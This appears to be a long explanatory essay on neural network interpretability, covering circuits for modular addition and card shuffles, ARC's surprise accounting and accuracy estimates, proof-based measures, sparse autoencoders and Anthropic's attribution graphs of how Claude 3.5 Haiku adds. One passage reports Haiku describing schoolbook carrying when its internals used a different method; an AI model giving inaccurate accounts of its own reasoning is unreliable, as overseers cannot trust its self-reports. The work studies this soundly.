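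This method has a weakness. Halfway between 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is halfway between 1 and 7, although the sums are different. In the formula for the score, the weakness appears as an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62, so the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.23. For 3 + 6, where the inputs are almost opposite each other, the factor is 0.22 and the lead is 0.08. Networks make up for this by using several circles, with different pairs almost opposite on each. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

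The extra factor also made it possible to tell the two methods apart. With a single circle left in place, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores. The clock formula accounted for about 75%, which would have seemed a reasonably good fit to anyone who had not considered the pizza formula.

Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from fixed to fully variable and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, with some possible hybrids in between. They also found many networks that fitted neither description. By their strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, compared with about 6% to 12% of deeper ones. Others arranged them in lines or in looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

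Even the pizza explanation treated one step as a black box: how the network turns the halfway point into the cosine and sine of the full sum. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues tried every input to confirm that the network does this, but did not explain how. The paper proposes that the hidden units together approximate an integral.

### Whether the two methods are really one

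McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 has a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition is met by 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second by 10, 23, 36 and so on, but only 10 meets both.

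This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 113 is prime, so it can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks do something similar with approximate lists. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so a unit with that frequency is active for a cluster such as 105, 0, 8 and 16, and most active near the middle of the cluster. Each active unit narrows down the answer, and with enough frequencies only the right answer fits all of them. The researchers first expected networks to use exact lists when the modulus has factors, but changed their minds when they found exact and approximate lists in the same network, with no real difference in how the units behaved.

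To test the idea, they trained networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, and replaced the activations of individual units with simple waves. The networks kept most of their accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated mixture of waves. The number of frequencies also grew with the modulus roughly as their theorem predicts.

The abstract account explains why such different networks all contain waves, and why they need several. But predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza, since only the pizza has trouble with opposite inputs. The right level of description depends on the question. Sullivan's climate scientist can ignore how a routine computes factorials, but a programmer who has to make it faster needs to know how it works.

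### A dispute about shuffles

Addition modulo 113 is what mathematicians call a group, a collection of operations that can be done one after another and that can each be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards in a row form another group, and any two rearrangements in succession have the same effect as some single one. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to name that single rearrangement, given only labels for the other two.

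Researchers concluded that the networks had learned a general version of the clock. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer a score that is highest when the candidate matches the product. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and the score for inputs a and b and candidate c is twice cos(w(a + b − c)), so the older result is a special case.

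They had the same kind of evidence as Nanda and colleagues. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance. They could read the product of the matrices almost exactly from the hidden units' activations, and removing it ruined the network's performance. They also found that networks trained the same way from different random starting weights ended up with different families of matrices, so a complete explanation of one network would not fully explain another.

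Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. Except in a trivial case, where the matrix is a single number, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. They thought the networks worked by elimination. Some units, for example, test whether the two shuffles together take the first card to fifth place. They do if the place where the first shuffle puts that card is the same as the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to fifth. The weights assign 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the place in the first shuffle and the opposite number to the place in the second, so the two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. If they don't cancel, the unit or a partner with reversed signs becomes active, which rules out every shuffle that takes the first card to fifth place. Together, the tests for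 all 25 combinations of card and place identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Their account implies that reversing the signs on one side should ruin accuracy, because the numbers would no longer cancel, and that reversing both sides should change nothing. Accuracy was 0% with one side reversed and 100% with both reversed. They also predicted that a unit would work better if it responded to negative sums as well as positive ones, and the loss fell when they made that change. They say the matrix account gives no reason to expect this. They explained most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence as a side effect, since counting the facts two shuffles share gives numbers that correlate with the matrix scores.

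Both papers described their networks as completely reverse-engineered. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and concluded that each paper had found part of the solution. For example, the weights of a network trained on shuffles of four cards contain four points that form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular sides. Every shuffle of the corners corresponds to a way of turning or reflecting the tetrahedron, which can be written as a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed these matrices. Stander and colleagues had noticed that each unit responds in the same way to all shuffles that take a given corner to the same place. With five cards, the points need four dimensions.

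The new account also explained why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices far more often than another. Wu and colleagues showed that a circuit for the first family needs at least 25 units, compared with at least 100 for the second.

They then tested the explanations more strictly by trying to turn each into a proof that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while those based on the elimination account guaranteed nothing for any of them. A proof can fail even if the explanation is true, because there are many ways to turn an informal idea into a proof, and some give a weaker guarantee than necessary. But when Wu and colleagues examined the networks where their own proof had failed, many really did differ from their description. They claim to understand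 only about half of the networks.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the elimination account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the account, results consistent with it supported it only weakly.

The three groups had every weight, could test every input and knew the relevant mathematics, yet two of them were confident of explanations that turned out to be incomplete. Removing parts of a network shows which parts matter, but people can agree on that and still disagree about what the parts do. Choosing between their explanations takes an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, and it is hard to think of one before somebody has proposed a rival explanation. The dispute also continued after the attempt to settle it. In 2025, McCracken and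 colleagues still described the elimination account as having refuted the matrix account's claim to be universal.

### Tiny networks and familiar mathematics

The addition network is about as well understood as any learned solution, by the criteria drawn from the philosophers' arguments. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to a few formulas, their interventions on it had the results they expected, and a reader who has followed the sum modulo 7 has learned the method. This refutes the claim that a learned solution must remain a black box because nobody wrote it.

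All these networks are tiny, however. There are also only 12,769 sums modulo 113 and 14,400 pairs of five-card shuffles, so researchers could check their explanations against every possible input, which is impossible with photographs or sentences. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network, and they thought larger ones would require automated methods. Stander and colleagues chose fully grokked networks partly because these tend to contain cleaner circuits, which are easier to explain.

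The researchers also knew the mathematics beforehand. They recognised the waves because breaking a pattern into waves is the standard way to analyse anything that repeats. They would have no such clue with one of Boge's Actually Smart Hans networks. Because the subject was arithmetic, nobody learned anything new about it from understanding the networks.

Lillicrap and Kording could therefore accept all these results and keep their doubts about networks for Go or photographs, because addition modulo 113 has a one-line rule and, in their view, those tasks do not. The failures may be more informative than the successes, because if specialists can fully account for only about half of a set of networks that shuffle five cards, a complete account of a large network is probably far off.

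## Formal measures of how complete an explanation is

The two groups whose explanations of the shuffle networks turned out to be incomplete might have noticed sooner if they could have measured how much was missing. ARC, the AI safety nonprofit, has proposed such a measure, based on estimates of how well a network performs. Other researchers grade an explanation by the mathematical proofs it makes possible.

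### Working out a network's score without testing it

Someone who knows exactly why a network gets answers right should be able to work out how often it does. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 with a collection of trained networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters, therefore equates explaining a network with giving a mechanistic estimate of its performance. A researcher makes such an estimate by deducing the network's accuracy from its weights rather than extrapolating from test runs.

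Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, admits that his colleagues have no clear definition of "mechanistic". The usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In one of his examples, the task is to estimate what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 do. A pollster would estimate 52% for all of them. Someone following Winer's rule would correct a default estimate of 50% only for the 1,000 numbers she had checked, so her overall estimate would stay almost exactly at 50%.

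A mechanistic estimate can still be worthless. For example, if a network has to choose one of ten positions, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that ignores the weights. One of ARC's measures therefore compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Random sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. It is hard to beat, since a thousand runs of a network that is right 95.3% of the time will typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well, given suitable advice about the network's structure.

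### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, quantifies how surprising a network's performance still is to someone who has the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss.

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation adds surprise of its own whenever something in it holds only by coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly guessing 256 coin tosses in a row, which is 256 bits of surprise.

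The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four possible input combinations. Noticing this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so one half or the other is always TRUE. Checking this takes another 22 comparisons between matching parts of the two halves, which brings the total to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

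ARC says that someone fully understands a network if the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. The circuit's maker knew he had chosen the top half at random and copied it in negated form, so he had no reason to expect a better explanation. It is harder to say how many bits of optimisation went into a trained network.

### A network with ten parameters

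The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and then report the position of the second-largest. In the smallest, the list has only two numbers, x and y, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The network has two units, p and q. After reading x, their activations are

p = max(0, x)

q = max(0, −x)

After it reads y, they become

p′ = max(0, y − Ap + Bq)

q′ = max(0, −y + Cp − Dq)

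The network then computes an output for each position and chooses the position with the higher one:

output for x = Ep′ − Fq′

output for y = −Gp′ + Hq′

The letters A to H stand for eight positive weights. ARC rescaled the other two parameters, the weights on the incoming numbers, to +1 and −1 without changing any of the network's answers.

If all eight weights are 1, the formulas reduce to y − x for the first output and x − y for the second. For the list 3, 5, the outputs are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the 3. ARC built this version by hand, and its output is always correct.

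The trained network's weights are less tidy, with A and D at most 1 and B and C at least 1. Suppose A is 0.8, C is 1.3 and x is 1. If y is above 1.3, only p′ is active, and the network gives the correct answer, x. If y is below 0.8, only q′ is active, and the network gives the correct answer, y. Between 0.8 and 1.3, both units are active, and the network switches from one answer to the other at a weighted average of these two values, which depends on the output weights. The network is completely accurate only if this average is exactly 1.

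Negative values of x also give three cases, so the plane of pairs (x, y) divides into six regions, which meet at the origin. In each region, the difference between the outputs is a weighted difference, ax − by. In four regions, the answer is always right. In the other two, where x and y are close together, the answer is always right only if a and b are equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

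The network therefore errs only in two thin wedges next to the line where x equals y. Together they span an angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle:

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

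ARC's tally of surprise is as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of A, B, C and D is above or below 1.
- 4 bits for checking whether a or b is larger in each of the four safe regions.
- 22 bits for finding that a and b agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both of the other regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. The four comparisons in the middle seem to follow from the sizes of A, B, C and D, so a stricter count might give 36. ARC considers 40 a plausible match for the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. It is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

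### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It has 32 parameters, and ARC no longer considers checking every region one by one good enough. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

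A network with 16 units that reads ten numbers has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Here, ARC's researchers looked for features, and identified what five of the units approximately compute:

- Unit 2 holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest one.
- Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number has raised the maximum.
- Unit 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number.
- Unit 6 holds the same difference, but leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum.
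- Unit 1 holds it with the third-to-last number left out.

All these maxima also count zero as a candidate, so they are never negative. Leaving a number out is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the list 2, 9, 4, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, the second-largest number, while leaving out any other number keeps it at 9. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and built a 22-unit network that is right 99% of the time.

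ARC nevertheless calls its explanation incomplete. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections and are hard to separate. Nobody has matched the trained network's units with those of the hand-built network, which has more. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the units become more complicated. The hand-built network shows a good way to do the task, but ARC cannot use it to deduce that the trained network should be right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%.

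ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggested testing each method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have met the challenge. Keane, a reader who tried, sorted the units into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons" and described how they behave given which of them are active at each step, but wrote that this account was incomplete. Such a description may be a real advance in understanding, but it does not meet the challenge until someone can calculate the accuracy from it.

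The most successful mechanistic estimates so far are for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) started from the known distribution of the inputs and calculated how its mean, spread and finer details of its shape change from layer to layer. For networks 256 units wide, this was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method also worked well for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error of under 30%. That many samples would probably not have included a single such event.

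This result supports the conjecture that deduction can compete with sampling, but only where there is no learned solution to explain. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case that requires identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate.

### Better explanations and shorter proofs

Another way to measure how well someone understands a network is to ask them to prove how accurate it is. It takes no understanding to prove that the network is right at least 0% of the time, or to prove its exact accuracy by trying every input, given enough computing power. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a high accuracy without trying every input.

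In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers. They trained each one to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy. They found that the transformers use attention to give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copy whichever gets the most weight, so they usually report the largest.

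The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that relied on this explanation to different degrees. For example, they showed that it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers, because a network that is right on the relevant lists of this kind is also right on the mixed ones. These were the average results for four of the proofs:

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations needed |
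|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | about 2 million |

Gross and colleagues also estimated how many free values each proof leaves unexplained. The proof that checks every list leaves about a billion, the second proof about 16,000, and the others about 8,000, so shorter proofs tended to go with more understanding. Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, because the explanation is only approximately true. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it grades an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, however someone arrived at it.

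Small errors that nobody can explain weaken the proofs' guarantees. A proof has to hold in the worst case, so whatever the explanation leaves out must be counted as doing as much harm as possible. Suppose a carpenter lays 100 planks end to end, and each may be up to a millimetre too long or too short. He can guarantee only that the total is within ten centimetres, although the errors will probably partly cancel and leave a much smaller one. Gross and colleagues had a good approximation of the product of several tables of weights, but when they approximated each table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

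ARC, which funded this work, concluded that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers to assume that the unexplained parts have no special structure until somebody points one out. Mathematicians make a similar assumption when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. ARC applied this approach to the network that finds the largest of four numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But these estimates carry no guarantee, and they may be badly wrong if the network contains a structure that everyone has missed.

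### How hard it is to find a circuit

A perfect measure of explanations would not help anyone find an explanation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. One of their problems is to find, for a given network and input, a set of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are removed. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible sets of units.

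Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that stays fast as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder. The researchers think this partly explains why some published circuits match a network on the test inputs but not on others.

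Some easier problems have fast solutions. For example, a researcher can delete units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and at least one of its units is necessary, though many others may do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that an existing automated method, which removes components one by one, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. Such a circuit may be useful but still too large to explain anything.

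These results concern the worst case. If the common belief is right, no fast method will find the smallest circuit in every possible network. But the networks that training produces may be easier, just as programs routinely solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible, though they think the evidence so far is against it. The results also do not rule out successes like the explanation of modular addition, or understanding that does not require a smallest circuit, as when Pomerleau found the grass without searching through sets of units.

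Winer raises a more extreme case, in which someone scrambles a network's weights so thoroughly that reading them reveals no more than running the network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled this way. Because no analysis of the finished network would help in this case, ARC plans to watch networks during training and record each structure as it forms.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director distinguishes two assumptions behind this plan. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, even how often a large language model solves maths problems, which nobody can currently predict from its weights. He puts the chances that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at "less than 50-50".

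### Whether anyone has to understand the explanation

A method could score well on these measures without anyone understanding how the network works. ARC concedes that its own analysis of the ten-parameter network was close to brute force, since it checked the regions one by one. Surprise accounting discourages this in larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain. But it sets no limit on an explanation's length, so the explanation of a huge network with the lowest possible total surprise might still run to a hundred million bits. If a network has memorised a list of facts and there is no shorter explanation, ARC accepts the list itself as good enough.

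ARC hopes that computers will find its explanations by the same kind of search that trains networks, and it does not claim that people could read them. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". It aims to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it happen, and then to train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. This would let people predict and change what the network does, two of the abilities that suggest understanding, but it would not give them a simple idea that they could teach or use elsewhere.

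People can also understand something useful about a network and still score badly on a formal measure, as Pomerleau would have with his explanation about the grass. ARC's researchers could not calculate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network, but they learned enough from five of its units to build a more accurate network.

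## Studies of the insides of large language models

GPT-J, a modest-sized language model, has about six billion parameters, roughly 14 million times as many as the 432-parameter network that ARC could not fully explain. Nobody has fully explained such a model. Researchers instead look for the features and circuits behind particular behaviours, and addition is one of the behaviours they have studied most closely.

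### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

Researchers can seldom understand a language model by picking one unit, usually called a neuron, and looking at the texts that activate it, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

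Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example. Suppose their activations are (1, 0) when a text mentions cats, (−0.5, 0.87) when it mentions contracts and (−0.5, −0.87) when it mentions cheese. These are three directions in a plane, 120° apart. To detect cats, a later part of the network multiplies the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, adds the products and ignores a negative total. The total is 1 for cats and −0.5 for contracts or cheese. Similar sums detect the other two concepts. But the first neuron reacts to all three concepts, so nobody could say what it means by itself.

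The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If a text mentions both cats and contracts, each of their sums comes to about 0.5 instead of 1, and if it mentions all three, the activations cancel out. Most texts mention only a tiny fraction of the concepts a model has learned, so the arrangement makes room for more concepts with only occasional confusion between them.

### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

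A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations x from one place in the model, turns them into a much longer list of numbers f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the model's activations. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make this total as small as possible:

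‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second forces most of the list to be zero. For the two neurons above, the list would ideally have three entries, and usually one of them would be active. Each entry is an unnamed candidate feature, so a researcher has to read the texts that activate it most and think of a label.

An autoencoder shows which features are active, but not how they produce one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a related tool, a transcoder. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The transcoder learns to produce the same output as the blocks from the same input, using a few active features. The researchers then put the transcoder in place of the blocks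 to make a replacement model, which does approximately the same job with more readable parts.

The approximation is fairly rough. The Anthropic researchers built a replacement with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024. About 235 features were active at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations had an error of about 22%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

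### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps how features led to one output on one prompt. To draw it, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine where it gets information from. They fix these patterns in the replacement model and add a correction wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

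With attention fixed, the effects of features on each other simply add up. The strength of the arrow from a feature s to a later feature t is

strength = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the total input to t is the sum of all the arrows that point to it. The corrections have arrows too, but they consist of whatever the replacement failed to reproduce, so nobody can interpret them or trace them further back.

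Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the parts with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the items and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of items may still remain, so a researcher groups similar features by hand and labels the groups.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until somebody tests it there. For example, Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the graph for this answer runs from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that it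 used an intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not rely on that step alone.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has parallel paths. One path is for rough size and leads from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another is only for last digits. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so together the paths give 95.

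If this is right, interfering with one path should damage only its part of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths, but the match between the 8 and 9 + 9 may be a coincidence.

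The researchers can also explain why the model needs a feature for the pair 6 and 9. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect that two numbers add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The first two sums contain the same numbers in the same positions as the last two, so the feature's combined total for the first two equals its combined total for the last two. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be as well. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular kinds of pairs.

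The same feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. They also found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Somebody who understood the feature from simple sums could have predicted this change, so the explanation passes tests of both transfer and intervention.

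When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph showed the same features as before. Haiku was right that 6 and 9 produce the final 5, but it described carrying a 1, whereas the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, separately from learning to add. People therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of how it reached a result.

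### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they admit that this is hard to quantify. The cases they published are the successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs leave a large gap because the method holds attention fixed. When a multiple-choice question asks in which year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chooses B, 1945. The graph traces this to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. In another case, Haiku refused a badly misspelled request for malicious software. Nearly everything in the graph at the misspelled words consisted of correction terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could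 not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something has suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

The labels that researchers give to features can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so a label such as "say 'during'" hides finer distinctions that the model makes. They also mislabelled features for addition when they relied on example texts, and at first thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can make such a plot for a feature related to refusing requests, and they expect labels to be less reliable there. An explanation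 with plausible labels can still be wrong about the model.

### Rules of thumb or trigonometry

Before Anthropic published its graphs, two other groups studied addition in openly available models. Their conclusions sound incompatible, although both groups studied the models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. In Llama3-8B, the roughly 200 neurons in each later layer with the greatest effect on the answer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of possible answers in that range. The activity of others depended on whether the first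 number was even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29%, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. On average, more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The researchers had expected mistakes where too few heuristics applied.

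Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They found that nine values capture most of what GPT-J uses to represent a number a below 100 when it adds. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

When T = 10, for example, numbers with the same last digit share a point on a circle. The line and one circle form a helix, like a spiral staircase where the height gives the number and the direction gives its last digit.

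To test this, they ran the model on one sum, such as 20 + 15, and inserted its activations for a different first number, such as 36. They measured how much the score of the new answer, 51, rose. On average, inserting all the activations at the best layer raised it by 8.34. An approximation built from the nine values raised it by 7.21, and one built from powers of a by only 3.09. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that these models use a form of the clock method that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network. In GPT-J, some middle layers combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

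The two accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that takes its input from the circle for T = 10 is most active for certain last digits, so it will seem to follow a rule such as "ends in 5". A neuron that relies on the line will seem to follow a rule about size. The heuristics may be what the waves look like in single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found both accounts broadly consistent with their graphs, which combine rough size with exact last digits. But they found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which the waves do not describe.

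The main disagreement is over whether these findings amount to one algorithm. A model could calculate the position of the sum from cosines and sines, as the clock method does, or get the same position from a table of memorised pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation in the model. Their formulas for individual neurons recovered about 75% of the performance, but Zhong and colleagues' work on the pizza method shows that a formula can fit fairly well even when the model uses a different method. In Haiku, the features for pairs of digits suggest that the model uses something like a table for at least part of the addition.

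The answer may also vary between models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two kinds of evidence by following addition through the layers of one Llama model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many language models represent numbers with wave patterns, but that in models trained only to add, the patterns depended on how the text was divided into tokens. When an answer spans several tokens of three digits each, the model must compute remainders after division by 1,000, and circles appear in the representation. When every number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation varies with the training method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, where going round a smaller circle might seem more natural.

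### Models that are easier to read

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced the vast majority of a model's weights to be zero, which left each neuron with few connections. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted text equally well, and looked in each for circuits that could do given tasks. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

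A model with few connections predicts text less well than an ordinary model of the same size. Gao and colleagues found that they could improve the trade-off between capability and readability by increasing the total number of parameters, but then most of the additional parameters are zeros. Understanding a sparse model also does not explain an existing model, which may perform the same task in a different way. The team proposes training a sparse model whose activations correspond to those of the ordinary model, so that people can study the sparse one instead. As with Anthropic's replacement models, researchers would then have to show that both models work in the same way.

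Even a single weight may have a meaning in a sparse model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds short explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models, but not for the weights of ordinary models, where one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. Pomerleau's difficulty in reading weights one by one therefore comes partly from how people usually train networks.

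### Contents that a model could put into words

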